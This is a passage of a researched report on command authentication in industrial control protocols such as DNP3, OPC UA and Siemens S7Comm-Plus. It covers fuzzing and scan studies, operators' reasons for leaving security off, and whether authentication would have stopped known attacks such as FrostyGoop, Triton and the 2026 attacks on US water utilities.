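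Crain had evidence that this happens. In 2013 and 2014, he and Chris Sistrunk tested DNP3 products from many vendors by sending them malformed messages, a method called fuzzing. Nearly all the products failed on some kinds of message. A single message could crash the DNP3 software or send it into an endless loop, and for many vendors' products, a message broadcast to all devices was enough to do this. More than 80 percent of the flaws were in the application layer, which handles function codes and objects. The standard has hundreds of pages on that layer, compared with 21 and 7 on the two layers below it. The true share may be higher, because the tests skipped some of the most complicated optional features, such as file transfer.

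These figures describe DNP3 in general. Crain and Bratus argue that they also apply to the authentication scheme, because version 5 puts its messages in the same application layer. Their argument starts from what the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike called the cryptographic doom principle, that a receiver should verify a message before doing anything else with it. If the receiver does so, an attacker needs a valid key to reach the fragile parsing code. Otherwise, the attacker can crash the device before it checks the authentication tag.

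How much a version 5 device has to parse first depends on the mode.

| Type of message | What the device parses in the application layer before checking the tag |
|---|---|
| Authentication not required | Everything, because there is no tag |
| Challenge and reply | The command's function code |
| Aggressive mode, read from the front | Every object in the message |
| Aggressive mode, tag taken from the end | The function code, the first object and the tag |

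Aggressive mode, which EPRI recommends for saving bandwidth, puts the tag after all the objects. The obvious way to reach the tag is to parse every object in front of it. Crain and Bratus found that a program can more safely locate the tag by counting back from the end of the message, since the tag has a known size, and check it before parsing any objects. The standard didn't mention this method, and Crain and Bratus expected many programmers to miss it.

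Crain and Bratus also found security messages in which a field's length is given both by an explicit number and by how much of the message remains. The standard let programmers use either, so if the two disagree, two devices can take different bytes as the cryptographic data. They compare this to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that also involved two conflicting lengths. They advise programmers to compute both lengths and reject the message if they differ.

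Their other main objection is that version 5 requires authentication for only 21 of DNP3's 34 function codes. A utility may leave an outstation's reports unauthenticated, although these have the most complicated structure of any DNP3 messages, and unsolicited reports accounted for a disproportionate share of the flaws. Because reports travel towards the control centre, an intruder at an unguarded remote site could use the connection to attack the master, the best-protected machine in the system and the one that commands all the others. One of the exempt functions also lets a sender stop an outstation from reporting events.

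### The reply from DNP3's maintainers

The DNP Users Group had responded to the fuzzing results two years before the article appeared. In September 2013 the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2013) quoted the group's chairman, Jake Brodsky, saying that "the protocol is sound". He added that Crain and Sistrunk were helping the technical committee write tougher tests. A month later the blog summarised a report in which the group attributed the flaws to individual vendors' software. The group also acknowledged that its certification tests check whether devices work together, but not necessarily whether they withstand bad input.

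Nearly every vendor makes mistakes in the same layer of DNP3, so the design of that layer probably contributes to them, even though a careful programmer can parse the protocol safely. The maintainers seem to have moved towards this view. In the 2019 post that explained the plans for version 6, blytkerchan described DNP3's security as "bolted on", the phrase Crain and Bratus had used as a criticism. The new authentication layer in version 6 sits below the application layer, so a device can check a message before it parses any objects.

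In the mailing list thread *Do you plan to support DNP3-SAv6 when it is released?*, Morgan (2020) asked Crain whether version 6 of DNP3 Secure Authentication resolved his concerns. Crain replied that it addressed "all of my most important architectural concerns" and that his remaining complaints did not much affect security.

### The person behind the master

A separate layer does not help an outstation identify the person who gave a command. Version 5 tried to do this, but the committee withdrew the feature because the master had to hold every user's key. The Oxford proof is consistent with this, because it treats the user and the master as a single party. The proof shows that the command came from whoever holds the user's key, which in a real control centre is the master's software.

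Suppose Alice and Bob work at the same master, with session keys *K*ᴬ and *K*ᴮ. When Alice opens a breaker, the master sends *t* = MAC(*K*ᴬ, *c*, *m*), where *c* is the outstation's challenge and *m* is the command. The master could compute the same tag if Bob had given the order, or if nobody had. The tag therefore shows the outstation only that the master sent *m* and attributed it to Alice.

The 2011 text of *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* recommended that devices log entire messages along with their authentication data. An auditor would face the same ambiguity even with these logs.

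The withdrawal had little practical effect because few device makers had built the feature. *Progress in DNP3 security*, an earlier post on blytkerchan's blog, reports that almost all the vendors at a joint test in autumn 2014 had left out public keys as well. The 2019 post says the related standard IEC 62351-5 was also going to drop individual users. A utility can still set up several links between one master and one outstation, each with different rights. But an intruder who controls the master has the combined rights of all those links.

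Public-key signatures solve only part of the problem. In OPC UA, a user can keep a private key on a smart card, where the client program cannot copy it. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA* (Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer, 2025) shows that the user signs the server's certificate and a fresh random value with this key at the start of a session. After that, the client program attaches a session token to each request. The server therefore knows that the user logged in, but must trust the client program that the user ordered a particular change.

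To prove that she issued each command, Alice would have to sign it herself, on a device that shows her what she is signing and that the client program does not control. That would be slow for an operator who changes dozens of settings in a shift. When an AI agent signs requests on behalf of its user, the signatures likewise do not prove that the user issued them.

### New flaws in OPC UA

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported finding no systematic errors in the OPC UA standard. But Diemunsch and colleagues used ProVerif, a program with much the same purpose as Tamarin, and found eight new vulnerabilities and other weaknesses in version 1.05, six of which also affected version 1.04. The OPC Foundation acknowledged all of them and adopted most of the proposed fixes.

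The number of options may help explain why earlier reviewers missed these problems. The security rules take up 528 pages in five documents. A plant chooses among two families of cryptography, three levels of message protection, two policies on certificates and three ways for users to log in, which makes 36 combinations. Sessions can also pass from one user to another, as at a change of shift, or move to a new channel. Diemunsch and colleagues had to work out which guarantees should hold in each combination before they could test any of them. Under one of the certificate policies, the server accepts every certificate it receives, so a valid tag on a message no longer shows that the sender is a program the plant has approved.

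Vendors also introduce problems. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (2021) examined a range of OPC UA products and software libraries and found that many lacked support for some of the protocol's security features. So a plant cannot assume that an OPC UA device it buys has all the protections in the standard.

Clark and Chothia compared OPC UA with DNP3 version 5 and two other protocols that do not use TLS. SSP-21, developed in a California research programme for energy utilities, had the strongest security properties, but none of the devices they looked at supported it. OPC UA was therefore the best available choice.

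### One private key for a whole family of controllers

The fourth protocol in that comparison, S7Comm-Plus, connects Siemens controllers to the engineering software that programs them. Siemens gave each controller a private key and put the matching public key in the software. At the start of a session, the software generates a fresh secret and encrypts it so that only a holder of the private key can recover it. Both ends compute a session key from that secret, and every later message carries a MAC.

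The exchange lets the software check that it has reached a genuine controller, but the controller cannot check who is running the software, because the software has no secret of its own. Unless the plant has also set a password, the MAC shows only that a command came from whoever opened the session.

Even the check on the controller relied on a shared key. Clark and Chothia recount that researchers who reverse-engineered the protocol found the same private key in every controller with the same model and firmware version. In October 2022 the security company Claroty disclosed that it had obtained the key for the S7-1200 and S7-1500, two of Siemens's main lines of controller. Siemens warned that an attacker who extracted the key from one controller could use it against the whole product family, to read protected configuration data or interfere with connections. EPRI had warned utilities in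 2014 that using the same DNP3 key everywhere created this kind of risk. A utility can at least change its own DNP3 keys, whereas the Siemens key was built into the product.

Siemens said there was no practical way to manage and distribute separate keys in industrial systems when it introduced the shared-key design in 2013. Newer versions give each controller its own certificate and run the connection over TLS. A plant has to update both the controller's firmware and its engineering project to use these protections, so controllers that haven't been updated still rely on the shared key.

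### Certified products with broken authentication

The Siemens key was an unusually far-reaching mistake, but weak authentication was common in other manufacturers' products. In June 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a survey of 56 vulnerabilities in equipment from ten manufacturers. Many came from design decisions more than programming errors. Some products accepted engineering commands without authentication. Others had authentication that an attacker could bypass, weak cryptography, or no reliable check on the origin of new firmware. More than a third of the vulnerabilities could expose passwords or other credentials.

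Of the affected product families, 74 percent had some form of security certification. Forescout blamed evaluations that were narrow in scope, used vague definitions of security and focused on testing whether functions worked. The figure does not show that certified products are less secure than others, because the survey did not count certified products without such flaws. But a buyer who relied on the certificate would have had little reason to ask whether anyone had tried to get past the authentication.

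## Where was it adopted, and why do most operators leave it off?

Few industrial devices on the public internet use the protections that standards bodies have added to their protocols. In *Missed Opportunities* (2022), Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues searched the internet for ten protocols used in factories, buildings and smaller connected devices. Of the 967,551 services that answered, 6.5 percent offered TLS. Among the older industrial protocols, to which TLS was added later, the share was 0.4 percent.

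### A scan of ten protocols

Between April and July 2021, Dahlmanns and colleagues contacted about 3.7 billion addresses, the whole of the older and more common IPv4 address space. They tried 20 ports, the numbered entry points at which a computer accepts connections. Any program can use an open port, so they also tried to set up a TLS connection, then sent a correctly formed message in the expected protocol, and counted a host only if it replied in that protocol. On the port reserved for Modbus with TLS, about 3.1 million addresses seemed to be open and 8,211 completed a TLS connection, but none answered in Modbus.

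| Protocol | Origin of its TLS version | Hosts answering without TLS | Hosts offering TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Retrofit | 30,083 | 0 |
| DNP3 | Retrofit | 503 | 5 |
| IEC 60870-5-104 | Retrofit | 4,484 | 1 |
| Siemens S7 | Retrofit | 6,507 | 1 |
| EtherNet/IP | Retrofit | 1,613 | 111 |
| Tridium Fox | Retrofit | 23,297 | 123 |
| Fox Platform | Retrofit | 23,447 | 82 |
| OPC UA | Original design | 2,193 | 0 |
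| AMQP | Original design | 130,485 | 23,908 |
| MQTT | Original design | 291,344 | 39,061 |
| CoAP | Original design | 420,780 | 76 |

Some hosts offered both versions and appear in both columns. Tridium Fox and Fox Platform are two services of the same building automation system. Most OPC UA servers rely on the protocol's own message security and do not need TLS, so OPC UA's zero is less alarming than it looks.

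The scan found seven hosts with TLS and about 41,600 without it across the first four protocols in the table, and most of the seven were test systems. Modbus had only had a TLS version for three years by then, a short time for equipment that stays in service for decades, but DNP3 and IEC 60870-5-104 had had theirs for seven years.

TLS was more common overall among protocols designed with it, at 7.2 percent, but their age doesn't explain much of the difference. Nearly all of those TLS hosts ran AMQP or MQTT, whose servers pass messages between many devices and are often in a cloud provider's data centre, where the provider can manage the certificates. Forty-five percent of the MQTT hosts with TLS had certificates from authorities that support automatic issue and renewal. CoAP is just as modern, but almost nobody used TLS with it. EtherNet/IP is an older factory protocol that had TLS added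 later, yet it reached 6.4 percent. All 111 of its TLS hosts appeared to run one product, Rockwell Automation's FactoryTalk Linx, and all accepted only strong cryptography. Dahlmanns and colleagues think the manufacturer probably chose those settings.

A controller can also offer TLS without authenticating the commands it receives. On the web, TLS normally proves only the server's identity. A controller is usually the server, so it has to request a certificate from the client to verify who is sending commands. Only 11 percent of the TLS servers that Dahlmanns and colleagues reached requested one, and a quarter of those accepted a certificate that the researchers had signed themselves.

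Other operators had set up TLS with keys that anyone could download. The researchers found 6,858 MQTT and CoAP hosts using one of three certificates whose private keys a software developer had published as examples. The developer agreed to remove the keys, but the newest version of the software still included them when the paper appeared.

### OPC UA with the security turned off

A plant that runs OPC UA already has software with authentication built in, so the cost of new equipment can't explain leaving it off. For *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues scanned the IPv4 internet every week from February to August 2020 and examined the settings of the servers they found. The last scan reached 1,114 servers that offered data or functions, many of them on controllers from well-known makers such as Bachmann, Beckhoff and Wago. The researchers judged the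 settings of 92 percent of these servers to be deficient.

That figure combines faults that differ greatly in severity. On 280 servers, the strongest protection available relied on SHA-1, a hash function that the OPC UA standard had deprecated in 2017. Exploiting it would still have taken an attacker some effort. Another 270 servers, or 24 percent, offered only the mode with no message security, so clients could not send them authenticated commands.

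The most serious finding is that the researchers could log in to 493 servers, 44 percent of the total, without a name or password. They classified 295 of these as production systems and 42 as test systems, based on the kinds of data they saw, and could not classify the rest. On a third of the 493, anonymous users had permission to write to more than a tenth of the values, including one named "rSetFillLevel". The researchers changed nothing, so they did not learn what such a write would do. Judging by their names, none of the functions open to anonymous users would have moved machinery directly.

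Of the servers that offered anonymous access, 71 otherwise required a protected channel. Messages on such a channel carry valid tags but don't identify the sender.

One certificate turned up on 385 devices in 24 networks. Dahlmanns and colleagues reported this to the manufacturer in April 2020. The manufacturer replied that distributors and operators did not read or understand the manual, which warns against reusing certificates, and in June it sent its customers security information. The number of devices sharing the certificate rose from 263 in February to 387 in August, so a distributor was evidently still copying it from one installation to the next. The share of deficient servers stayed between 91 and 94 percent over those seven months.

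### Devices that a scan cannot reach

Internet scans miss plants whose equipment sits on an internal network or behind a virtual private network (VPN). They also miss devices that listen on unusual ports and devices that reject connections from unknown clients. Devices in this last group are the most likely to have good security, while operators who expose a controller to the internet are probably less careful than most. The percentages therefore cannot represent industry as a whole.

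Another limitation of the 2021 scan is that it looked only for TLS. It would have missed DNP3 Secure Authentication, which works inside DNP3's own messages and has no separate port. An outstation that requires a MAC for every breaker command may still answer a harmless query from anyone, and the scan would then have counted it among the 503 hosts without TLS.

Two more recent studies deal more with how many devices are exposed than with whether those devices check who is commanding them. *Unconsidered Installations* (2024) looks for connected devices on IPv6, the newer address space that the Aachen group left out. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* relies on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, which cannot query many industrial services directly.

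For networks that no scanner can reach, the best evidence comes from people who inspect or run them. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with four other US government departments and agencies, states that most such networks operate without authentication or encryption. Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guide adds that where newer protocols offer secure versions, operators often have them disabled to simplify integration or to stay compatible with older devices. It gives no count, but its account is consistent with the scans.

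### What operators told CISA

On 10 February 2026 CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*, a study of why operators leave these protections off. CISA staff interviewed owners and operators in the water and wastewater, transportation, chemical, energy, and food and agriculture sectors. Manufacturers and standards bodies worked with the agency on the study, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Interviews can reveal reasons that scans would miss, but they don't reliably show how common each reason is.

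Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that cost was a main barrier for operators. They said that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component itself did. Some also have to pay a licence fee, and there are further costs for training, a system for managing certificates, and faster processors for the cryptography. GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) notes that CISA singled out manufacturers who charge extra to enable secure communication, and describes an owner who had to remove an entire architecture after the vendor of a proprietary system went out of business.

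Many operators feared that adding security would stop the plant. They worried that old devices would take too long to compute a signature, and cited the 3-millisecond limit for the most urgent substation messages. Encryption might also overload slow field networks. Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) quotes Richard Groome, a specialist at the security company e2e-assure, who says that safety certification can also rule out a retrofit. Groome recommends monitoring instead, which his company sells, but the obstacle he describes is plausible because a manufacturer can't freely change software that an assessor has certified as safe.

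Some engineers go further and doubt that cryptography belongs in this equipment at all. In a white paper, SEL, a manufacturer of protective relays, questions whether the general use of cryptography in power systems "does more harm than it does good". If cryptography makes a relay act too late, people can be exposed to a fault current or equipment can burn. The argument is strongest for relays and much weaker for a pump that a water company adjusts a few times a day.

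Operators also feared that encryption would stop them from reading their own network traffic. Engineers read it to diagnose faults, and security staff watch it for commands that look wrong. Many of those interviewed assumed that secure communication always meant encrypting everything, so they rejected message signing, even though it leaves the traffic readable.

### Expired certificates and keys without an owner

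Most operators CISA interviewed said that a public key infrastructure was difficult to set up and maintain, and that they needed outside help with it. Part of the difficulty is that certificates expire. When Dahlmanns and colleagues ran their 2021 scan, guidelines for public certificates limited their lifetime to 398 days. Under the same rule, a plant with 1,000 devices would replace about 18 certificates a week, and a controller in service for 20 years would go through 18 of them. Many plants can interrupt a process only during planned maintenance.

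Many private authorities issue certificates that last much longer. These need fewer renewals, but a stolen key stays useful for longer, and staff get little practice at replacing keys.

The operators worried that a device would discard a critical safety message because someone had forgotten to renew a certificate. Some were considering not enforcing expiry dates at first. Similarly, under IEC 62351-3, which covers power systems, an expired certificate does not close the connection. This seems reasonable for a plant, as long as the device raises an alarm. An expired certificate usually means that someone forgot to renew it, whereas a revoked one may mean that someone has stolen the key.

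It's often unclear who is responsible for renewing certificates. Help Net Security reports that operations staff look after the field devices and security teams run the certificate system, and that neither group is always fully responsible for a certificate from issue to replacement. The security team may not know when a controller can safely go offline, while the engineer who does know may have no access to the certificate authority. An outside contractor can help coordinate the work, but GovWin IQ says CISA found that inadequate contracts with such firms are themselves a cause of insecurity.

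Cost is probably not the whole explanation. The servers in the OPC UA scan already had the necessary software, yet hundreds of them still offered no message security or let anyone log in. To use the security features, someone has to create certificates, install them at both ends and diagnose failed connections. An engineer who wants the production line running by evening can avoid that work by choosing the setting with no security.

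### Sign broadly, encrypt selectively

CISA advises operators to sign OT traffic broadly and to encrypt it only where the content is sensitive, as with passwords and key exchanges. The first priorities are remote access and firmware uploads, followed closely by changes to a controller's program and traffic between parts of the network.

Signing messages without encrypting them meets several of the objections from the interviews. A signed Modbus command stays readable, so engineers can still trace a fault and monitoring tools still work. A receiver that finds a bad tag can also log the problem and act on the message anyway, whereas a receiver that cannot decrypt a message has nothing to act on. CISA's zero trust guide notes that expired certificates need not halt operations if the messages are unencrypted.

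According to GovWin IQ, the study recommends that operators begin by signing messages without discarding any that fail the check, then tighten the rule as they gain confidence. In the early phase, a forged order to open a breaker would still open it, though it would also set off an alarm. Until the operator sets the controller to reject messages that fail the check, the keys and certificates the plant paid for provide only monitoring.

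CISA's two documents conflict slightly on encryption. The zero trust guide suggests that where a plant does encrypt, it should prioritize register addresses and function codes, because they reveal what an operator intends, and leave the constant stream of measurements unencrypted. But monitoring tools most need to read those addresses and codes. A plant probably has to decide link by link. On a leased line through a telephone company, a stranger reading the commands may be the greater danger, while inside the plant it is usually more useful for the defenders to see them.

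Manufacturers could spare operators much of the work. CISA asks them to include secure communication by default, publish test results for its speed and bandwidth, and provide a clearer path for upgrading old equipment.

### How water companies came to use DNP3 Secure Authentication

The best-documented success is in the water industry. WITS began as a British effort to let water companies mix telemetry equipment from different suppliers. It produced a profile of DNP3, a document that specifies which of the standard's many options a device must support and how. The association WITS PSA maintains the profile, and its *Security Considerations* explains that the profile relies on DNP3 Secure Authentication wherever the link is open to attack.

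Water companies' pumping stations and reservoirs are scattered over the countryside and report by radio, dial-up telephone or the public internet. The association regards radio and telephone links as open to attack, telephone links because nobody can guarantee to keep a number secret. It recommends adding a VPN for links over the internet. On a private mobile network, it sees a threat only from insiders. A water company with outstations on radio therefore could not assume, as operators of a single fenced site tend to, that its network was isolated.

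WITS also made the keys easier to manage. Its profile defines one user with one role, which permits every action. It therefore does not distinguish between people at the control centre, but the DNP Technical Committee later dropped that feature for everyone. With a single user, each outstation needs only one long-term key, and nobody has to add or remove users when staff change jobs.

The profile probably helped with purchasing too, although WITS does not say so. If only one company wants authentication, it has to persuade the maker of its outstations and the maker of its master station to build the same version, and neither has much reason to go first. When many companies name the same profile in their tenders, both makers can expect buyers. Companies can also switch suppliers without giving up the protection.

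In early use, makers of WITS devices found that version 2 of the scheme did not specify what a device should do in some situations, such as a restart or an unrequested report. They agreed on answers with the DNP Technical Committee, which wrote them into version 5. WITS also required authentication for opening or deleting a file before version 5 made that part of the standard.

This is evidence of working products and real installations, but it doesn't establish how many outstations have the check switched on. It also shows how an early adopter can get stuck on an old version. In January 2016, more than three years after version 5 became a standard, WITS PSA reported that both of the available master stations still supported only version 2. Several device makers used the same commercial DNP3 library, whose supplier gave existing customers the new security package free but required a separate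 licence to use version 5.

The association suggested that users consider version 5 if they had evidence of attacks, if someone had compromised their keys, or if they were spending money on site visits to change keys. Waiting for evidence of attacks is risky, because version 5 introduced the fuller set of counters that helps users notice them.

### Eleven vendors and 192 tests

American electricity companies worried instead about whether equipment from different makers would work together once authentication was on. DNP3 was the most widely used utility protocol in North America, and a typical company has outstations of many makes and ages. EPRI organised a trial to test this in 2014. Eleven vendors brought their products to a three-day session in September, and EPRI showed 15 of the successful tests to utilities at a workshop that November.

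EPRI had defined 192 test scenarios covering the protocol itself, different network layouts, and key management. Some involved mixed systems in which version 2, version 5 and devices with no security ran together. The vendors completed 162 scenarios, or 84 percent. The session revealed only two incompatibilities and three programming errors, a good result for a complicated standard that was two years old. These five faults are unlikely to account for all 30 remaining scenarios, and the vendors may not have had time for some of them in three days.

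Key management was the weakest part of the scheme. When EPRI planned the trial, nobody had yet designed the interface between some of the components that create keys and deliver them to the outstations, so the project had to do much of that work. A utility that had bought version 5 equipment the year before could have had outstations that checked commands correctly but no standard way to send them new keys from a central system. The trial showed that products from different makers could authenticate each other, which removed one reason for hesitating, but it could not show what the scheme would cost to run for ten years.

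### BACnet's second attempt

BACnet connects heating, ventilation, lighting and security equipment in buildings, often from several manufacturers. Its maintainers reportedly published a first security addendum that few manufacturers built into products, and later replaced it with BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC). The addendum defined its own scheme of keys and protected messages, while BACnet/SC runs over TLS, which office network staff already know.

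If that account is right, BACnet is almost the reverse of the WITS case. A manufacturer who implemented the addendum would have had hardly any other products to connect to, and a building owner who asked for it would have had few products to choose from. CISA lists BACnet/SC among the secure options that operators often have disabled, even though it uses familiar technology.

### Segmentation, one-way links and monitoring

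Operators who don't use protocol authentication usually protect the network around the controller. Segmentation divides the network into zones separated by firewalls, whose rules limit which machines may connect and for what purpose. A remote engineer typically has to log in to a jump host, a carefully protected computer that is the only way in. CISA strongly recommends jump hosts to add user authentication to old networks. The jump host can record that Alice logged in at nine o'clock, but the controller still receives a plain Modbus command, which it would accept from any other machine in the same zone.

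Segmenting a network can cost less than authenticating commands. A plant with 200 controllers behind one firewall can restrict access to all of them by changing the firewall, while authenticating commands might require replacing or updating all 200 devices and the software that controls them. The operators in CISA's study considered the cost of segmentation and monitoring more predictable and easier to justify than the cost of authentication.

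A one-way gateway, or data diode, gives a stronger guarantee than a firewall because it does not depend on rules that someone can get wrong. One common design has a light source on the plant's side of a fibre and only a sensor on the office side, so production figures can leave but no signal can come back. Nobody in the office or beyond it can send a command over that link, even with stolen passwords or keys. For a plant that needs only to export readings, this can be better protection than a MAC. It is useless for a control centre that has to open breakers 50 kilometres away, which is what DNP3 was designed to do.

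Monitoring tools work from a copy of the traffic, so they can't delay or block messages. They compare it with a normal pattern or with a description of what each device should do. This suits control networks, where the same machines exchange the same kinds of message all day. They may well detect an unfamiliar computer writing to a register, but they will have more trouble detecting a familiar computer that an intruder has taken over. CISA warns that monitors inside the network do not usually detect misuse of remote access until the intruder starts sending malicious commands, and by then a valve may already have moved.

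All of these measures depend on everything inside a zone being trustworthy. According to CISA's guide, people can bridge an air gap, misconfigure a virtual network or write firewall rules that let too much through, and GovWin IQ reports the agency's finding that Chinese state hackers have repeatedly entered supposedly segmented networks. Many sites have not taken even these measures. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the equipment involved in the 2026 attacks on American water systems was on the open internet, had a default password or none, and sat on unsegmented networks.

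CISA does not ask operators to choose between segmentation and authentication. Segmentation reduces the number of machines that can reach a controller, and authentication lets the controller reject unauthorized machines that still reach it.

### Conditions for adoption

Operators seem to have adopted retrofits mostly where one decision covered many sites. WITS made that decision for its members, and Rockwell apparently made it for users of FactoryTalk Linx. A plant that wants Modbus with TLS has to decide alone, find a controller and control software that both support it, and manage its own certificates. Because authentication works only when both ends support it, a shared profile or a manufacturer's default does more to spread adoption than any single buyer can.

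Someone also has to be able to manage the keys for as long as the equipment lasts. Water companies could manage one key for each outstation, and automatic renewal works for message servers in data centres. But a method can be convenient and still insecure. The distributor who copied one OPC UA certificate to hundreds of devices made the keys very easy to manage, but also let every device impersonate the others.

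Adoption also depends on how operators weigh the danger of an intruder against the harm of rejecting a genuine command. A radio link is plainly open to strangers, while a cable inside a fence looks safe until an intruder has reached the network. A water company can usually wait a few seconds and resend a command to a pump. When a relay rejects a genuine order during a short circuit, there is no time to resend it, so the owner needs far more confidence in the keys before allowing the relay to reject commands.

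These conditions come from a handful of cases, and WITS met nearly all of them at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most. The OPC UA results suggest that including the feature in a product is not enough. Operators had it but could still choose a setting that required no certificates.

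## Would authentication have stopped the known attacks on control systems?

Command authentication would have stopped some of the best-known attacks on control systems and made others harder, but it would not have helped prevent the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. Its effect depends mainly on where the harmful commands came from.

To judge each case, suppose the controller had required a valid authentication tag on every command, and the attackers had started with the same access they actually had. Attackers who controlled a machine that held the key could still have sent commands with valid tags.

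### Maroochy and FrostyGoop

In early 2000, Vitek Boden sent radio commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, using the kind of equipment he had worked with in his previous job. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds.

Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the system, and the council had turned him down for a job. The pumping stations could not distinguish his commands from the council's. A MAC would have stopped him if someone had changed the keys when he left. Otherwise, he might well have taken a working key with him, the kind of leak EPRI warned utilities about. Authentication could also have shortened the investigation. Engineers at first took the failures for faults in a new system, and a log of commands with valid and invalid tags would have helped them detect an intruder much sooner.

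In January 2024, attackers sent Modbus commands from their own computers to the controllers of a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for about two days in freezing weather. The security company Dragos described the malware, FrostyGoop, that July.

This is the clearest case for authentication among the attacks discussed here. The attackers had got into the company's network, but they were sending commands from machines that were not authorized to send them, and Modbus gave the controllers no way to detect this. According to Dragos, the attackers also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version, which left operators unable to monitor them. An attacker could remove authentication in the same way if a controller accepted old firmware from an unauthenticated sender, so authentication has to cover firmware as well as commands.

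### Ukraine and Triton

In December 2015, attackers took over operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers through the companies' own control software. About 225,000 customers lost power, some for up to six hours.

Authentication would have made no difference to the blackout, because the master would have put a valid tag on every command. Operators could have withheld approval only if each command had needed a signature from a device outside the workstation. The attackers also overwrote the firmware of devices that linked the control centres to the substations, so staff had to go out and close breakers by hand. Checking the origin of new firmware might have prevented that part of the attack.

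A year later, the Industroyer malware sent breaker commands from computers inside the network of Ukraine's transmission company. Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour.

Industroyer sent its own messages in the substation equipment's protocols, so it did not depend on an operator's screen. With authentication, it would have needed the key or a way to make the master's software apply the key. The attackers already controlled computers in that network, so they might have managed this, but it would have taken more work and given the company more chances to notice them.

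In 2017, attackers used an engineering workstation at a Saudi petrochemical plant to interfere with its safety controllers, which shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. Their malware, Triton, caused an error that made the controllers shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt.

Triton imitated the manufacturer's own protocol, which did not authenticate the sender. Authentication would again have made the attack harder, though malware on the engineering workstation might have been able to use that workstation's cryptographic key. The controllers had a simpler protection, a physical key switch that blocks reprogramming over the network when set to "run", but someone had left it set to "program".

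### The 2026 campaign against American utilities

The attacks on American utilities in 2026 came in two waves, the first of which had begun by March. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, describes attackers who reached internet-exposed controllers from rented servers, using the manufacturers' own programming software. They altered or deleted control programs, disabled shutdown and alarm functions, and falsified the values on operators' screens. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses at a few organisations.

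The second wave started on 26 and 27 July, when attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice of 30 July, reports incidents in at least seven states. By 20 August the figure was at least twelve. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set passwords on them, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. The FBI had seen this only on two models of Rockwell controller.

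According to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, CISA later said it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems nationwide in July. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these systems utilities, but one utility can own several systems. The figure also covers systems that attackers targeted, and some of those attacks may have failed.

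Accounts of the damage conflict. SecureWorld reports that CISA said none of the attacks caused significant disruption, and describes them as mostly attempts to explore and gain access. But CISA (2026) had warned on 30 July that the activity had led to boil-water notices and prolonged manual operation, and the FBI had received reports of lost pressure and flooding. These accounts agree only if "significant" means something like lasting harm to the water supply. In Clayton County, Georgia, officials advised residents to boil their water, then restored service within hours after tests showed the water was safe. Two New Jersey utilities switched to manual operation without interrupting service.

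### Who was responsible

US agencies attribute the first wave to a group affiliated with Iran, but their advisory predates the late July attacks. The FBI's notice about those attacks names no country, and no US agency appears to have formally attributed them since. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that the authorities suspected groups linked to Iran, and that Minnesota officials could not say whether one actor had carried out all the attacks there. A group called APT Iran claimed credit and said it was working with CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies connect to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. That claim is weak evidence, because such groups gain from looking more capable than they are, and APT Iran also boasted of access to power grids and telecommunications systems.

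On 30 November, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a longer investigation, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). It describes a sustained campaign by CyberAv3ngers against exposed control systems at water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. In 2023 the group mostly defaced operators' screens, but it has since moved on to manipulating safety controls. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that the group spent 18 months assembling and rotating rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software.

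Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, calls this a new campaign by the hackers behind the earlier attacks on water utilities. But according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the preparations Unit 42 traced ran from January 2025 to July 2026, overlapping with those attacks. Unit 42's findings make Iranian involvement in July more likely but don't establish who attacked any particular town.

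### Genuine software on a stranger's computer

The attackers in the first wave needed no custom malware. IntelFusions notes that their traffic could look like an engineer's ordinary work because it probably came from the same software engineers use. A controller that checked only for the manufacturer's software would have let them in. The controller needs to check that the software is running on a workstation the plant has approved, which requires a key or certificate specific to that plant.

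Some existing checks do not reliably establish who is making changes to a controller. In March 2026, Rockwell updated its warning about an old flaw that could let an attacker bypass authentication and use an unauthorised tool to change a controller's configuration. The Siemens controllers that shared one private key had a related weakness, because their design proved little about who was operating the engineering software.

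With keys specific to each plant, authentication would probably have stopped both waves. The attackers were on rented servers and, as far as the public accounts show, had not first taken over a machine that would have held a key. But the owners would have had to switch it on, and many had not used even the simpler protection they already had. In July the attackers used the controllers' own authentication to keep the owners out, by turning on password protection where it had been off and choosing the passwords themselves. Cyware, a security company, advises utilities to treat an unexpected password on a controller as a sign of a break-in.

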